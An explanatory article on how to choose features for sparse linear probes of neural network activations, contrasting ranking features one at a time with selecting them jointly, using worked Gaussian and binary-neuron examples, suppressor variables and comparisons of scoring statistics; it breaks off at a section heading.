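# Joint versus single-feature selection for linear probes of neural network activations

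## What does it mean to select features for a linear probe?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries and where. The property, called a *concept*, might be that a text is in French, that a verb is in the past tense, or that a photograph shows a lion. Each number that the probe may take as input is a *feature*. (This is the statistical sense of the word, and the one that matters for selection. Much interpretability writing uses "feature" for the property itself.) A single layer of a language model can supply thousands of features, but researchers often want a probe that needs only five of them, or one. To choose five, they can rank the features by how well each predicts the concept alone and take the top five, or they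 can look for five that predict it well together. The two procedures can return different sets.

### Activations and the probe

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, its activations, which one can write as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of a trained image network. Fitting a probe leaves the network as it was, and they compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Their classifiers chose among many image classes. For a concept that is either present or absent, the usual choice is logistic regression:

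$$P(\text{concept present} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad w\cdot x = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$$

Training chooses the weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ and the intercept $b$ to maximize the probability of the training labels, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The predicted probability exceeds one half exactly when $w\cdot x+b > 0$, so the probe divides the activation space in two with a flat boundary. The weight vector $w$ gives a direction in that space, a weighted combination of all $d$ coordinates. A probe that can give every feature a nonzero weight is called a dense probe.

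Linear probes are deliberately simple. Alain and Bengio distinguish information from its usable form with the example of a hex dump of a lion photograph, which contains the image but in a form that nobody could decode quickly. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Yet when they fitted probes along ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the share of images that the probe got wrong fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block of layers, because the later layers hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can use. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) gives much the same reason for using logistic regression to predict how cognitively demanding a prompt is. With such a simple classifier, success mostly reflects what the activations already make available.

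### Neurons and the residual stream

Whether it makes sense to pick out single features depends on where in the network they come from. Most current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers add information from other tokens. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as feed-forward layers) process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual-stream vector $h$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back to the stream:

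$$a = g(W_{\text{in}}h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,a$$

The entries of $a$ are the layer's neurons. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The same work explains why the stream's coordinates are not special. Suppose someone rotates every vector in the stream and rotates every matrix that interacts with the stream to compensate. The network still produces the same outputs, apart from a small effect of the normalisation step, but each coordinate of the stream now holds a different mixture of the old ones.

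The trick fails for neurons because $g$ acts on each entry separately. Suppose $g$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. It turns the vector $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The computation therefore singles out the neuron axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a *privileged basis* and typically reserves the word "neuron" for the coordinates of one.

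A claim that three particular residual-stream coordinates best predict French could be true of one network and false of a copy with a rotated residual stream, even if the two networks behave identically on every text. The same claim about three MLP neurons does not have this problem. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used MLP neurons for this reason in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they ran sparse probes for over 100 concepts on seven language models.

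Trained models do not fully fit the rotation argument. In large transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, which would be very surprising if the axes were arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as models without the rotations, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each weight.

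In practice, a residual-stream coordinate looks like a slightly better candidate feature than a random direction and a much worse one than a direction found by search. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), which calls these coordinates "neurons", matched each coordinate of one language model to the most correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher with the models' own axes in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation optimised for this matching did much better than either. When the paper fitted dense linear readouts of linguistic properties, the weights were also more concentrated on a few coordinates in the native axes than in rotated ones. These results fit poorly with *Contravariance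 Theory* (2026), which derives privileged axes for a transformer's attention and MLP branches but none for the residual stream.

For MLP neurons the advantage can be far larger. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced which components account for a model's behaviour on four tasks, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller when built from MLP activations than from MLP outputs. The paper hypothesizes that the privileged basis explains this difference. The result is about circuits rather than probes, but it supports the same conclusion.

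### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and latents

A privileged basis does not guarantee one neuron per concept. A network can also represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and Elhage and colleagues showed in their toy models that training can produce such arrangements when each concept is rarely present. Because these directions overlap, the presence of one concept slightly shifts the readings for others, which is called interference. Interference stays low when concepts are rare because they seldom occur together.

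A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition makes such neurons unavoidable, since there are more concepts than neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two concepts that lie along the two neuron axes of a plane. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, although the two directions are still perpendicular and don't interfere with each other. In either case, a probe on a single neuron doesn't get a clean signal.

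Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to obtain cleaner features. An SAE is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Ux+b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz+b_2$$

Training penalises both the gap between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and activity in $z$, so that most entries of $z$ are zero for any given input. These entries are called *latents*. Shi and colleagues prefer this word to the interpretability term "feature" because it is an open question whether the latents match anything the network itself represents. Since ReLU acts on each latent separately, selecting single latents makes sense for the same reason as selecting single neurons, but there are many more latents to choose from. Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activations of 512 neurons in dictionaries of between 512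 and 131,072 latents, and later dictionaries for larger models have tens of millions.

### Choosing k features out of d

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe with at most $k$ nonzero weights. Sparse probes can help locate information within a layer. If a dense probe detects French, the layer carries that information somewhere among its thousands of neurons, and a 1-sparse probe that does as well identifies a single neuron that carries it. A person can also inspect a handful of features individually, which would be impractical with thousands, to see what else activates them and notice if the probe relies on something other than the concept.

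Small feature sets also help when labelled examples are scarce. A probe with very many weights can fit its training labels even if they are random, and Alain and Bengio warn that the measurements of such a probe would be meaningless. Small sets also save storage. Some early layers of Inception v3, another image network, have a few million features, and a single probe on one of them took up more storage than the network itself. Alain and Bengio kept a random subset of the features, which is a kind of selection that ignores how useful each feature is.

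To select features properly one looks for the $k$ features on which a trained probe predicts best:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\ w\cdot x_i+b\big) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the weights } w_j \text{ nonzero}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for poor predictions. Fitting a probe on one set of features is ordinary logistic regression and takes a moment, but there are $\binom{d}{k}=\frac{d!}{k!\,(d-k)!}$ possible sets. With $d=1{,}000$ features, there are 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At a thousand probes per second, trying every triple would take about two days. A large dictionary with 131,072 latents has about 375 trillion triples, which would take about 12,000 years at the same rate. The general problem is NP-hard, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, so nobody knows a method that finds the best set quickly for every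 dataset.

*Single-feature scoring* avoids the count by never looking at sets. It gives each feature a score for how well that feature separates the two classes alone, sorts the scores and keeps the top $k$. The simplest score is the *mean difference*, the feature's average on positive examples minus its average on negative ones:

$$m_j = \bar{x}_j^{\,+}-\bar{x}_j^{\,-}$$

The ranking usually uses the absolute value of the mean difference $m_j$, since a feature that falls when the concept is present is as useful as one that rises. But the raw difference depends on the feature's scale. Suppose one neuron averages 5 on French texts and 4 on others, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class, while a second averages 0.6 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has the larger mean difference (1 against 0.5), even though its two classes overlap almost completely. Dividing by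 the within-class standard deviation $s_j$ gives the standardised mean difference $m_j/s_j$, which is 0.25 for the first neuron and 2.5 for the second, so the second now ranks higher.

*AbsTopK* (2025) applies a typical version of the procedure to SAE latents. It averages each latent over the tokens of a text, keeps the $k$ latents with the largest mean difference, fits a logistic regression to them, and tests it on new texts.

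*Joint selection* scores sets of features rather than individual features, so a feature's value depends on which others are in the set. If the two neurons with the highest individual scores are near copies of each other, the second adds almost nothing to the first. A feature with a low individual score can sometimes improve the set more than one with a high score. Methods range from exact search over sets to repeated pruning of a larger probe.

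Joint and single-feature selection differ in how they choose neurons. Gurnee and colleagues refit a logistic regression on the $k$ chosen neurons whichever method chose them, so the final weights take all $k$ neurons into account together, even when the neurons were chosen one at a time.

### Measuring the result

Comparing feature sets requires a measure of how well the probe performs. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when the concept is rare. If one text in a hundred is French, a probe that always answers "no" is right 99 per cent of the time. *F1* combines precision ($P$, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall ($R$, the share of actual positives that the probe finds) as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. By convention, the probe that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability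 that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Held-out testing* means computing such a measure on examples that were not used to build the probe, which includes selecting its features. Among 100,000 latents, a few will separate a few hundred examples by luck, so using the test examples to help choose the latents inflates the reported score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this. It tunes its probes by splitting the training data into five parts, selects the features again each time a different part is left out, and keeps separate examples for the final test.

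## How can features that predict poorly alone predict well together?

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its features, so it can cancel noise that two features share by subtracting one from the other. This works even when one of the two is unrelated to the concept. Scoring features one at a time cannot detect this effect.

Four invented features are enough to put numbers on the effect. Let $y$ be $+1$ for French texts and $-1$ for all others, with the two classes equally common, and let

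$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d + e, \qquad x_3 = 0.5y + n_3, \qquad x_4 = 0.5y + n_4$$

The noise terms $d$, $e$, $n_3$ and $n_4$ are independent of each other and of $y$. They are Gaussian with mean 0 and variances 9, 0.25, 1 and 1, respectively. For example, $d$ could represent how legalistic a text is, which is unrelated to its language. Then $x_1$ is a polysemantic neuron that responds to French and, more strongly, to legal prose. The neuron $x_2$ responds only to legal prose, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are weak, separate signs of French.

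### The best accuracy a linear probe can reach

Suppose that the features follow a Gaussian distribution in each class, with mean $\mu_+$ for positive examples and $\mu_-$ for negative ones, and that both classes have the same within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The vector $\delta=\mu_+-\mu_-$ lists the features' mean differences. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the features' variances within each class, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of features vary together there. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up with two features, one of which has the same mean in both classes.

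A probe with weights $w$ reduces each example to the single number $w\cdot x$. Within a class this number is Gaussian with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, and the centres of the two classes lie $w\cdot\delta$ apart (choosing the sign of $w$ so that this is positive). Since the classes are equally common and equally spread out, the best threshold lies halfway between the centres. Each centre is then $w\cdot\delta/(2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w})$ standard deviations from the threshold, so

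$$\text{accuracy}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

It remains to find the best $w$. Let $\Sigma^{1/2}$ be the symmetric matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. Then $w\cdot\delta$ equals the dot product of $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths:

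$$w\cdot\delta \;\le\; \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\;\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The two sides are equal when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Dividing by $2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$ gives

$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac12 D\right), \qquad D=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes, which measures the gap in units of the noise. A curved boundary would do no better on such data because, as Wilming and colleagues note, the rule with the lowest error is linear. Real activations are not Gaussian, and many neurons output zero for most inputs, but the formulas for the gap $w\cdot\delta$ and the variance $w^\top\Sigma w$ hold for any distribution. Only the conversion to accuracy through $\Phi$ requires a Gaussian distribution.

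For a single feature, $D$ is just the size of its standardised mean difference. The four features score as follows.

| Feature | Mean difference | Within-class standard deviation | Standardised mean difference | Best accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 63% |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 3.04 | 0 | 50% |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| $x_4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% |

Now suppose the probe may use two features. Neither ranking by standardised mean difference nor ranking by raw mean difference picks the best pair. The first picks $x_3$ and $x_4$. The second picks $x_1$ first and then either $x_3$ or $x_4$, which tie.

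| Pair | $D^2$ | Best accuracy | Which method picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ and $x_4$ | 2 | 76% | standardised mean difference |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ (or $x_4$) | 1.44 | 73% | raw mean difference |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ (or $x_4$) | 1 | 69% | neither |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 16.44 | 98% | comparison of all pairs |

One can check the last row with almost no algebra. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ cancels $d$ and leaves $y-e$, where $e$ has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The class means are $+1$ and $-1$, each two standard deviations from zero, which gives an accuracy of 97.7 per cent. The best weights, 1 and $-0.973$, raise this to 97.9 per cent, and using all four features raises it only to 98.4 per cent.

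In this model, every single-feature score (the mean difference, its standardised version, AUC and the accuracy of a 1-sparse probe) depends only on the feature's mean in each class and its variance, which is a diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. The scores do not depend on the off-diagonal entries. If we replaced $x_2$ with a feature that had the same variance, 9.25, but its own separate noise, all four features would keep the same scores, but the best accuracy of the first two together would fall from 98 to 63 per cent. More data would not help the ranking distinguish these cases, since it would only make the estimates of the same scores more precise.

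### Cancelling shared noise

For two features the formula can be written so that the effect of the second is visible. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be their standardised mean differences, with signs, and let $\rho$ be their correlation within a class. Then

$$D^2 = t_1^2 + \frac{(t_2-\rho t_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The first term is what feature 1 achieves alone. If feature 2 differed between the classes only because it is correlated with feature 1, its mean difference would be $\rho t_1$. Feature 2 helps more the further its actual mean difference is from $\rho t_1$, in either direction.

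A feature with no mean difference at all can therefore help a great deal. With $t_2=0$ the formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{t_1^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

which exceeds $t_1^2$ whenever the two features are correlated. Such a feature is called a *suppressor*: it is uninformative alone but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The term is an old one in statistics, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, trace it to work by Horst and colleagues from 1941. In the simplest version, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give, one feature is signal plus noise and the other is exactly that noise. Weights of 1 and $-1$ then recover the signal perfectly.

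Suppressors are easy to find outside neural networks. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure itself rises from a baseline that depends on age, so a model that knows the patient's age can subtract the baseline and judge what remains. Age improves the diagnosis although it is unrelated to the disease. (It follows that a large weight does not mark a feature as informative, which matters for anyone who reads a dense probe's weights.)

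A suppressor helps much more when it is strongly correlated with the feature it is paired with. In the four-feature example $\rho$ is 0.986, so adding $x_2$ multiplies the squared distance that $x_1$ achieves alone by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or 37. If the correlation were 0.3, the factor would be 1.1 and accuracy would rise only from 63.1 to 63.7 per cent. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ to beat $x_3$ and $x_4$, $\rho$ would have to exceed 0.88. A single suppressor therefore has to measure the noise rather precisely to be worth including in a small set.

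Several suppressors can each cancel part of the noise in the first feature. If all of them are uninformative alone, $\rho^2$ in the formula is replaced by the share of the first feature's within-class variance that they predict together. Ten neurons that each track a different tenth of the noise in $x_1$ would cancel it completely, although none of them is strongly correlated with $x_1$. A dense probe can use all ten, but a probe limited to two or three features cannot, so the same suppressors can help a dense probe greatly and a sparse one hardly at all.

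### Adding up independent signals

The features $x_3$ and $x_4$ also do better together than alone, because a probe that averages them keeps the French signal the same size while reducing the noise. Their noise is independent, so one feature can't be used to cancel the other's noise. With $\rho=0$, the formula reduces to $D^2=t_1^2+t_2^2$, the sum of the two features' squared scores.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) illustrates this with two features whose class means are $-1$ and $+1$ and whose noise is independent with standard deviation 1. When plotted, the two classes form round clouds centred at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The distance between the centres is 2 along either axis but $2\sqrt2$ along the diagonal, while the spread is the same in every direction. The separation therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and by the formula, accuracy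 rises from 84 to 92 per cent. Guyon and Elisseeff use the example to show that the second feature isn't redundant, even though it has the same distribution as the first, because its noise is independent.

With $k$ independent features as good as $x_3$, the distance grows only as $\sqrt{k}$, so accuracy improves slowly. Four of them reach 84 per cent and nine reach 93 per cent. It takes 16 to reach the 98 per cent that $x_1$ and $x_2$ reach together. Gurnee and colleagues report neurons that combine in roughly this way to detect the phrase "social security". Each is a poor detector alone because it also responds to much else.

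If all the within-class correlations are zero, $D^2$ is the sum of the squared standardised scores, so the $k$ features with the largest squared scores are also the best set of $k$. Ranking by the raw mean difference can still give the wrong order, as it does when it puts $x_1$ first.

Determining whether a fitted probe is cancelling noise or pooling separate pieces of information requires the covariance of the features as well as the probe's weights. Haufe and colleagues observe that the same weights that cancel noise in correlated features would pool separate pieces of information if the features were independent.

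### Wasting a place on a copy

Now let $x_4$ be an exact copy of $x_3$. Each still scores 69 per cent alone, so the standardised ranking still picks both. But the pair now reaches only 69 per cent, down from 76, because the probe's second feature repeats the signal and noise of the first and so adds no information.

An analyst could easily spot and remove an exact copy of a feature, but redundancy can be less obvious. For example, a feature $x_5$ could equal $x_3$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Alone, $x_5$ reaches 64 per cent accuracy, slightly more than $x_1$. Its standardised mean difference and its within-class correlation with $x_3$ are both 0.71. Since $x_3$ has a standardised mean difference of 1, the term $t_2-\rho t_1$ is exactly zero, and $x_5$ adds nothing to $x_3$ because all its information about the concept comes from $x_3$.

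It is tempting to conclude that one should avoid features that correlate strongly with those already chosen. The four-feature example is a warning against this, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a within-class correlation of 0.99 and are the best pair. What matters is how the correlation lines up with the class difference. Guyon and Elisseeff keep the class centres at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ and stretch the two clouds so that each feature alone looks the same as before. If both features have a within-class standard deviation of 1, their correlation enters through

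$$D^2 = \frac{8}{1+\rho}$$

When the clouds are stretched along the line between their centres, $\rho$ is close to 1. The noise pushes both features up or down together, just as the concept does, so no weighted sum can separate the noise from the concept. The pair reaches 84 per cent, no better than one feature. When the clouds are stretched across that line, $\rho$ is close to $-1$. The noise pushes one feature up while it pushes the other down, so it cancels out in their sum and the classes separate almost perfectly. Even a correlation of $-0.5$ gives 98 per cent, compared with 92 for independent noise. The single-feature scores are the same in both arrangements, so ranking by those scores cannot distinguish them.

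Kontoyiannis and Lucena reach a related conclusion about measurement in general in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*. They show that two equally noisy observations of a signal are often more valuable when they are correlated than when their noise is independent, although one would expect the opposite.

### The two best and the best two

Ranking features by how well they predict alone can also fail without correlated noise. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) shows that the best pair of measurements need not be the two that do best alone, even when the measurements are independent among examples that share a label. This cannot happen in the Gaussian model with a shared covariance, where the squared scores of independent features add. It requires features whose distributions have different shapes.

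Suppose that four neurons, each either on or off, are used to tell French texts from others. Two type A neurons are each on for 80 per cent of French texts and 20 per cent of others. Two type B neurons are each on for half of the French texts and never for others. All four fire independently within each class, and half of the texts are French. Alone, a type A neuron gives 80 per cent accuracy. A type B neuron gives 75 per cent, because it classifies every non-French text correctly but only half of the French ones. The mean difference, its standardised version and AUC all rank type A higher.

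The two type A neurons together still give only 80 per cent, because the probe follows them when they agree and does no better than chance when they disagree. Two type B neurons give 87.5 percent, since the probe misses a French text only if both stay off, which happens for a quarter of French texts. One neuron of each type gives 85 per cent. The best pair therefore contains neither of the two neurons that score best alone. A linear probe can use this pair by checking whether the sum of the two activations is above zero. Any neuron or latent that fires on only some of the target texts and never on any other text is a type B feature, and its individual score understates how much it adds to other type B features.

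Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, order all subsets of a list of measurements by the error of the best classifier on each. The only condition on this ordering is that adding a measurement can never increase the error. They prove that any ordering consistent with this condition occurs for some pair of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Therefore, when Gaussian features are correlated, the ranking of individual features doesn't determine which pair is best, and the ranking of pairs doesn't determine which triple is best.

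They conclude that no known procedure that builds up a set in steps, without trying every subset, is guaranteed to find the best one. The simplest such procedure, adding the best feature at each step, fails on the four-feature example. Starting from $x_3$, one of the two best single features, it adds $x_4$ and never tests $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair. But the theorem proves only that the bad orderings exist, not how often they occur in the activations of a trained network, where most features might be nearly independent or nearly redundant.

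### Why XOR is the wrong example for a linear probe

XOR ("exclusive or") is the standard textbook example of features that work only together. Two features each take values near 0 or 1, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is near 1. The two features together determine the label, but neither is useful alone, since half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones lie near each of its values. Guyon and Elisseeff use XOR to show that two useless features can become useful in combination, but add that the boundary between the classes is not linear.

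A linear probe trained by logistic regression gains nothing from combining these two features. The positive examples lie at two opposite corners of a square and the negative ones at the other two, so both classes have their mean at the centre. The gap $\delta$ between the means is therefore zero, and so is $w\cdot\delta$ for every choice of weights. If the clumps are tight, a straight line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four correctly, but logistic regression doesn't learn it. When all the weights are zero and the intercept matches the share of positive examples, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to each weight is proportional to that feature's mean difference. Those differences are zero here, so the slopes are too. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero slope is a minimum. Training therefore leaves every weight at zero, and the probe assigns every example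 the same probability.

A logistic probe gains nothing from a set of features if each feature has the same mean in both classes. This does not depend on XOR or on Gaussian noise. A suppressor therefore helps only if at least one other feature differs in its mean between the classes.

That difference can be tiny. In *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, Hamilton constructs a linear regression in which two variables each have almost no correlation with the outcome but together predict it perfectly. The same happens to a probe when the first feature is $0.01y+d$ and the second is $d$. With $d$ as noisy as before, the first feature alone is right 50.1 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. Their difference is $0.01y$, which gives the label without error. Ranking features one at a time makes this pair look as useless as the XOR pair, but a linear probe can use this one.

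The distinction also matters when judging a set by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. When the classes are equally common, the XOR pair has one full bit of mutual information with the label, the most any set can have. A search guided by this measure would choose the pair, but a linear probe trained on it would learn nothing. A linear probe can use the information only if something first computes the right nonlinear combination of the features. In a variant by Gjølbye and colleagues, the label is the sign of a product of two hidden signals, and the best classifier subtracts the noise from each measurement and then multiplies the results. If a later layer of a network did that multiplication, a probe there could read the label from one neuron, but a logistic probe on the layer before could not read it from any set of features.

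## Which single-feature scores are used, and when are they enough?

Researchers who rank neurons or latents one at a time mostly use a few standard statistics. Gurnee and colleagues list the absolute mean difference and mutual information among the scores earlier work applied to neurons. They also use the mean difference to discard most of a layer's neurons before running slower methods on the rest. Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, looked for signs of hazardous proteins inside a protein-design model by computing the AUC (also written AUROC) of each of 12,288 latents.

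All of these scores take little compute, even for a very large dictionary. Some are the same score under different names, while others can rank quite different features highest.

### Scores built from the mean difference

Let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of positive and negative examples and $n$ their sum. With the mean difference $m_j$ and the pooled within-class standard deviation $s_j$, three familiar statistics are

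$$T_j = \frac{m_j}{s_j}\sqrt{\frac{n_+n_-}{n}}, \qquad F_j = T_j^2, \qquad r_j = \frac{T_j}{\sqrt{T_j^2+n-2}}$$

$T_j$ is the two-sample t-statistic, and $r_j$ is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label. $F_j$ is the F-statistic from an analysis of variance, which compares the spread between the class means with the spread within the classes. The square root in $T_j$ is the same for every feature because all the features come from the same examples, and $r_j$ always rises with $T_j$. The top $k$ features are therefore the same whether they are ranked by the size of the standardised mean difference, the t-statistic, the F-statistic or the correlation.

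One variant of the t-statistic is an exception to this agreement. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, estimate the variance separately in each class and divide $m_j$ by $\sqrt{S_{+j}^2/n_+ + S_{-j}^2/n_-}$. With equally many positive and negative examples, this equals the pooled statistic $T_j$, but the two can differ greatly when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 texts out of 1,000 are French, and a latent is on for five of them and for no other texts. The pooled version gives about 31, because its variance estimate is mostly based on the 990 other texts, where the latent is always off. The separate version gives 3, because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the French mean from only ten texts.

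### Rare firing and outliers

AUC depends only on the order of a feature's values, with a tie between a positive and a negative example counted as one half. Features are ranked by how far their AUC is from 0.5 in either direction. Rescaling a feature doesn't change its AUC, and one extreme value can barely change it. For example, a neuron might average 1 on 100 French texts and 0 on 100 others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. If its activation on one non-French text were 100 instead, the mean difference would drop to about zero, as would all the scores built from it, but the AUC would fall only from 0.76 to 0.75.

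Mutual information is harder to compute because it depends on the whole distribution of the feature in each class. A common estimator uses nearest neighbours. For each example $i$, it finds the distance to the $q$-th nearest example with the same label, where $q$ is often 3 and distance means the gap in the feature's value. It then counts the other examples of either label that lie within that distance, $c_i$, and computes

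$$\hat I_j = \psi(n)+\psi(q)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\psi(n_{y_i})+\psi(c_i)\big]$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of examples that share the label of example $i$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. If the two classes don't overlap, every $c_i$ equals $q$ and, for equally common classes, the estimate is about $\log 2$, or one bit. If the feature is unrelated to the concept, about half of the neighbours have the other label, $c_i$ is near $2q$, and the estimate is near zero.

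As with the XOR pair, mutual information can be high for a pattern that a linear probe can't use, such as a neuron that is either very high or very low on French texts and close to its average on all others. The nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information is also too low for latents that almost never fire. If a latent fires on only two or three examples, the search for their neighbours has to include examples where the latent is zero, and these come from both classes.

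Three hypothetical latents show how much the scores can disagree. Each latent is either off or on at a fixed value, and half of the texts are French.

| Latent | On for French texts | On for other texts | Value when on | Mean difference | Standardised mean difference | AUC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 10% | 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.550 | 0.052 |
| Broad | 60% | 45% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.016 |
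| Loud | 2% | 1% | 20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.505 | 0.001 |

The raw mean difference ranks the loud latent first, although that latent is nearly useless, and AUC ranks the broad latent first. The standardised mean difference and mutual information both favour the selective latent, even though it misses nine in ten French texts.

AUC ranks the two latents correctly for a 1-sparse probe, since the broad latent alone gives 57.5 per cent accuracy and the selective one 55. For a larger set the order can reverse, as it did for the type A and type B neurons. If latents fire independently within each class, ten like the selective one would together detect 65 per cent of French texts with no false positives, giving 83 per cent accuracy, while ten like the broad one would reach only 69 per cent. SAE latents are off for most inputs, and many respond to only a narrow part of a concept, so AUC is a questionable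 default for choosing more than one latent.

### Uncorrelated features and whitening

In the Gaussian model, ranking by the standardised mean difference already finds the best $k$ features if none are correlated within a class. One can force the correlations to zero by *whitening* the activations, that is, by replacing $x$ with $z=\Sigma^{-1/2}x$. The within-class covariance of $z$ is the identity matrix, and its mean difference is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. The squared entries of that vector add up to

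$$(\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)^\top(\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta=D^2$$

so single-feature scores on the whitened coordinates account for everything a linear probe could achieve. For the polysemantic neuron $x_1$ and its suppressor $x_2$, whitening produces two coordinates with squared scores of 9.67 and 6.78, which add up to the $D^2$ of 16.44 that the pair reaches together. The suppressor no longer looks useless because it is no longer a separate feature. The higher-scoring coordinate is $1.55x_1-1.30x_2$.

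Sparse probes are usually meant to locate a concept in a few neurons. In a real layer, each whitened coordinate can mix thousands of neurons, so finding that three whitened coordinates predict French would not locate French in three neurons. The number three would not mean much either, because any rotation of $z$ is also white. For any concept, one such rotation puts all of $D^2$ into a single coordinate, the output of the best dense probe, which makes the concept look 1-sparse.

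Milder transformations keep features interpretable. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, give the example of a person's weight at ages 2, 9 and 18. The three weights are strongly correlated, but the weight at 2 and the two later increases are less correlated and still easy to interpret. The equivalent for neurons would be to add the difference $x_1-x_2$ as a feature, but this requires already knowing which neurons to pair.

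### When there are too few examples to estimate correlations

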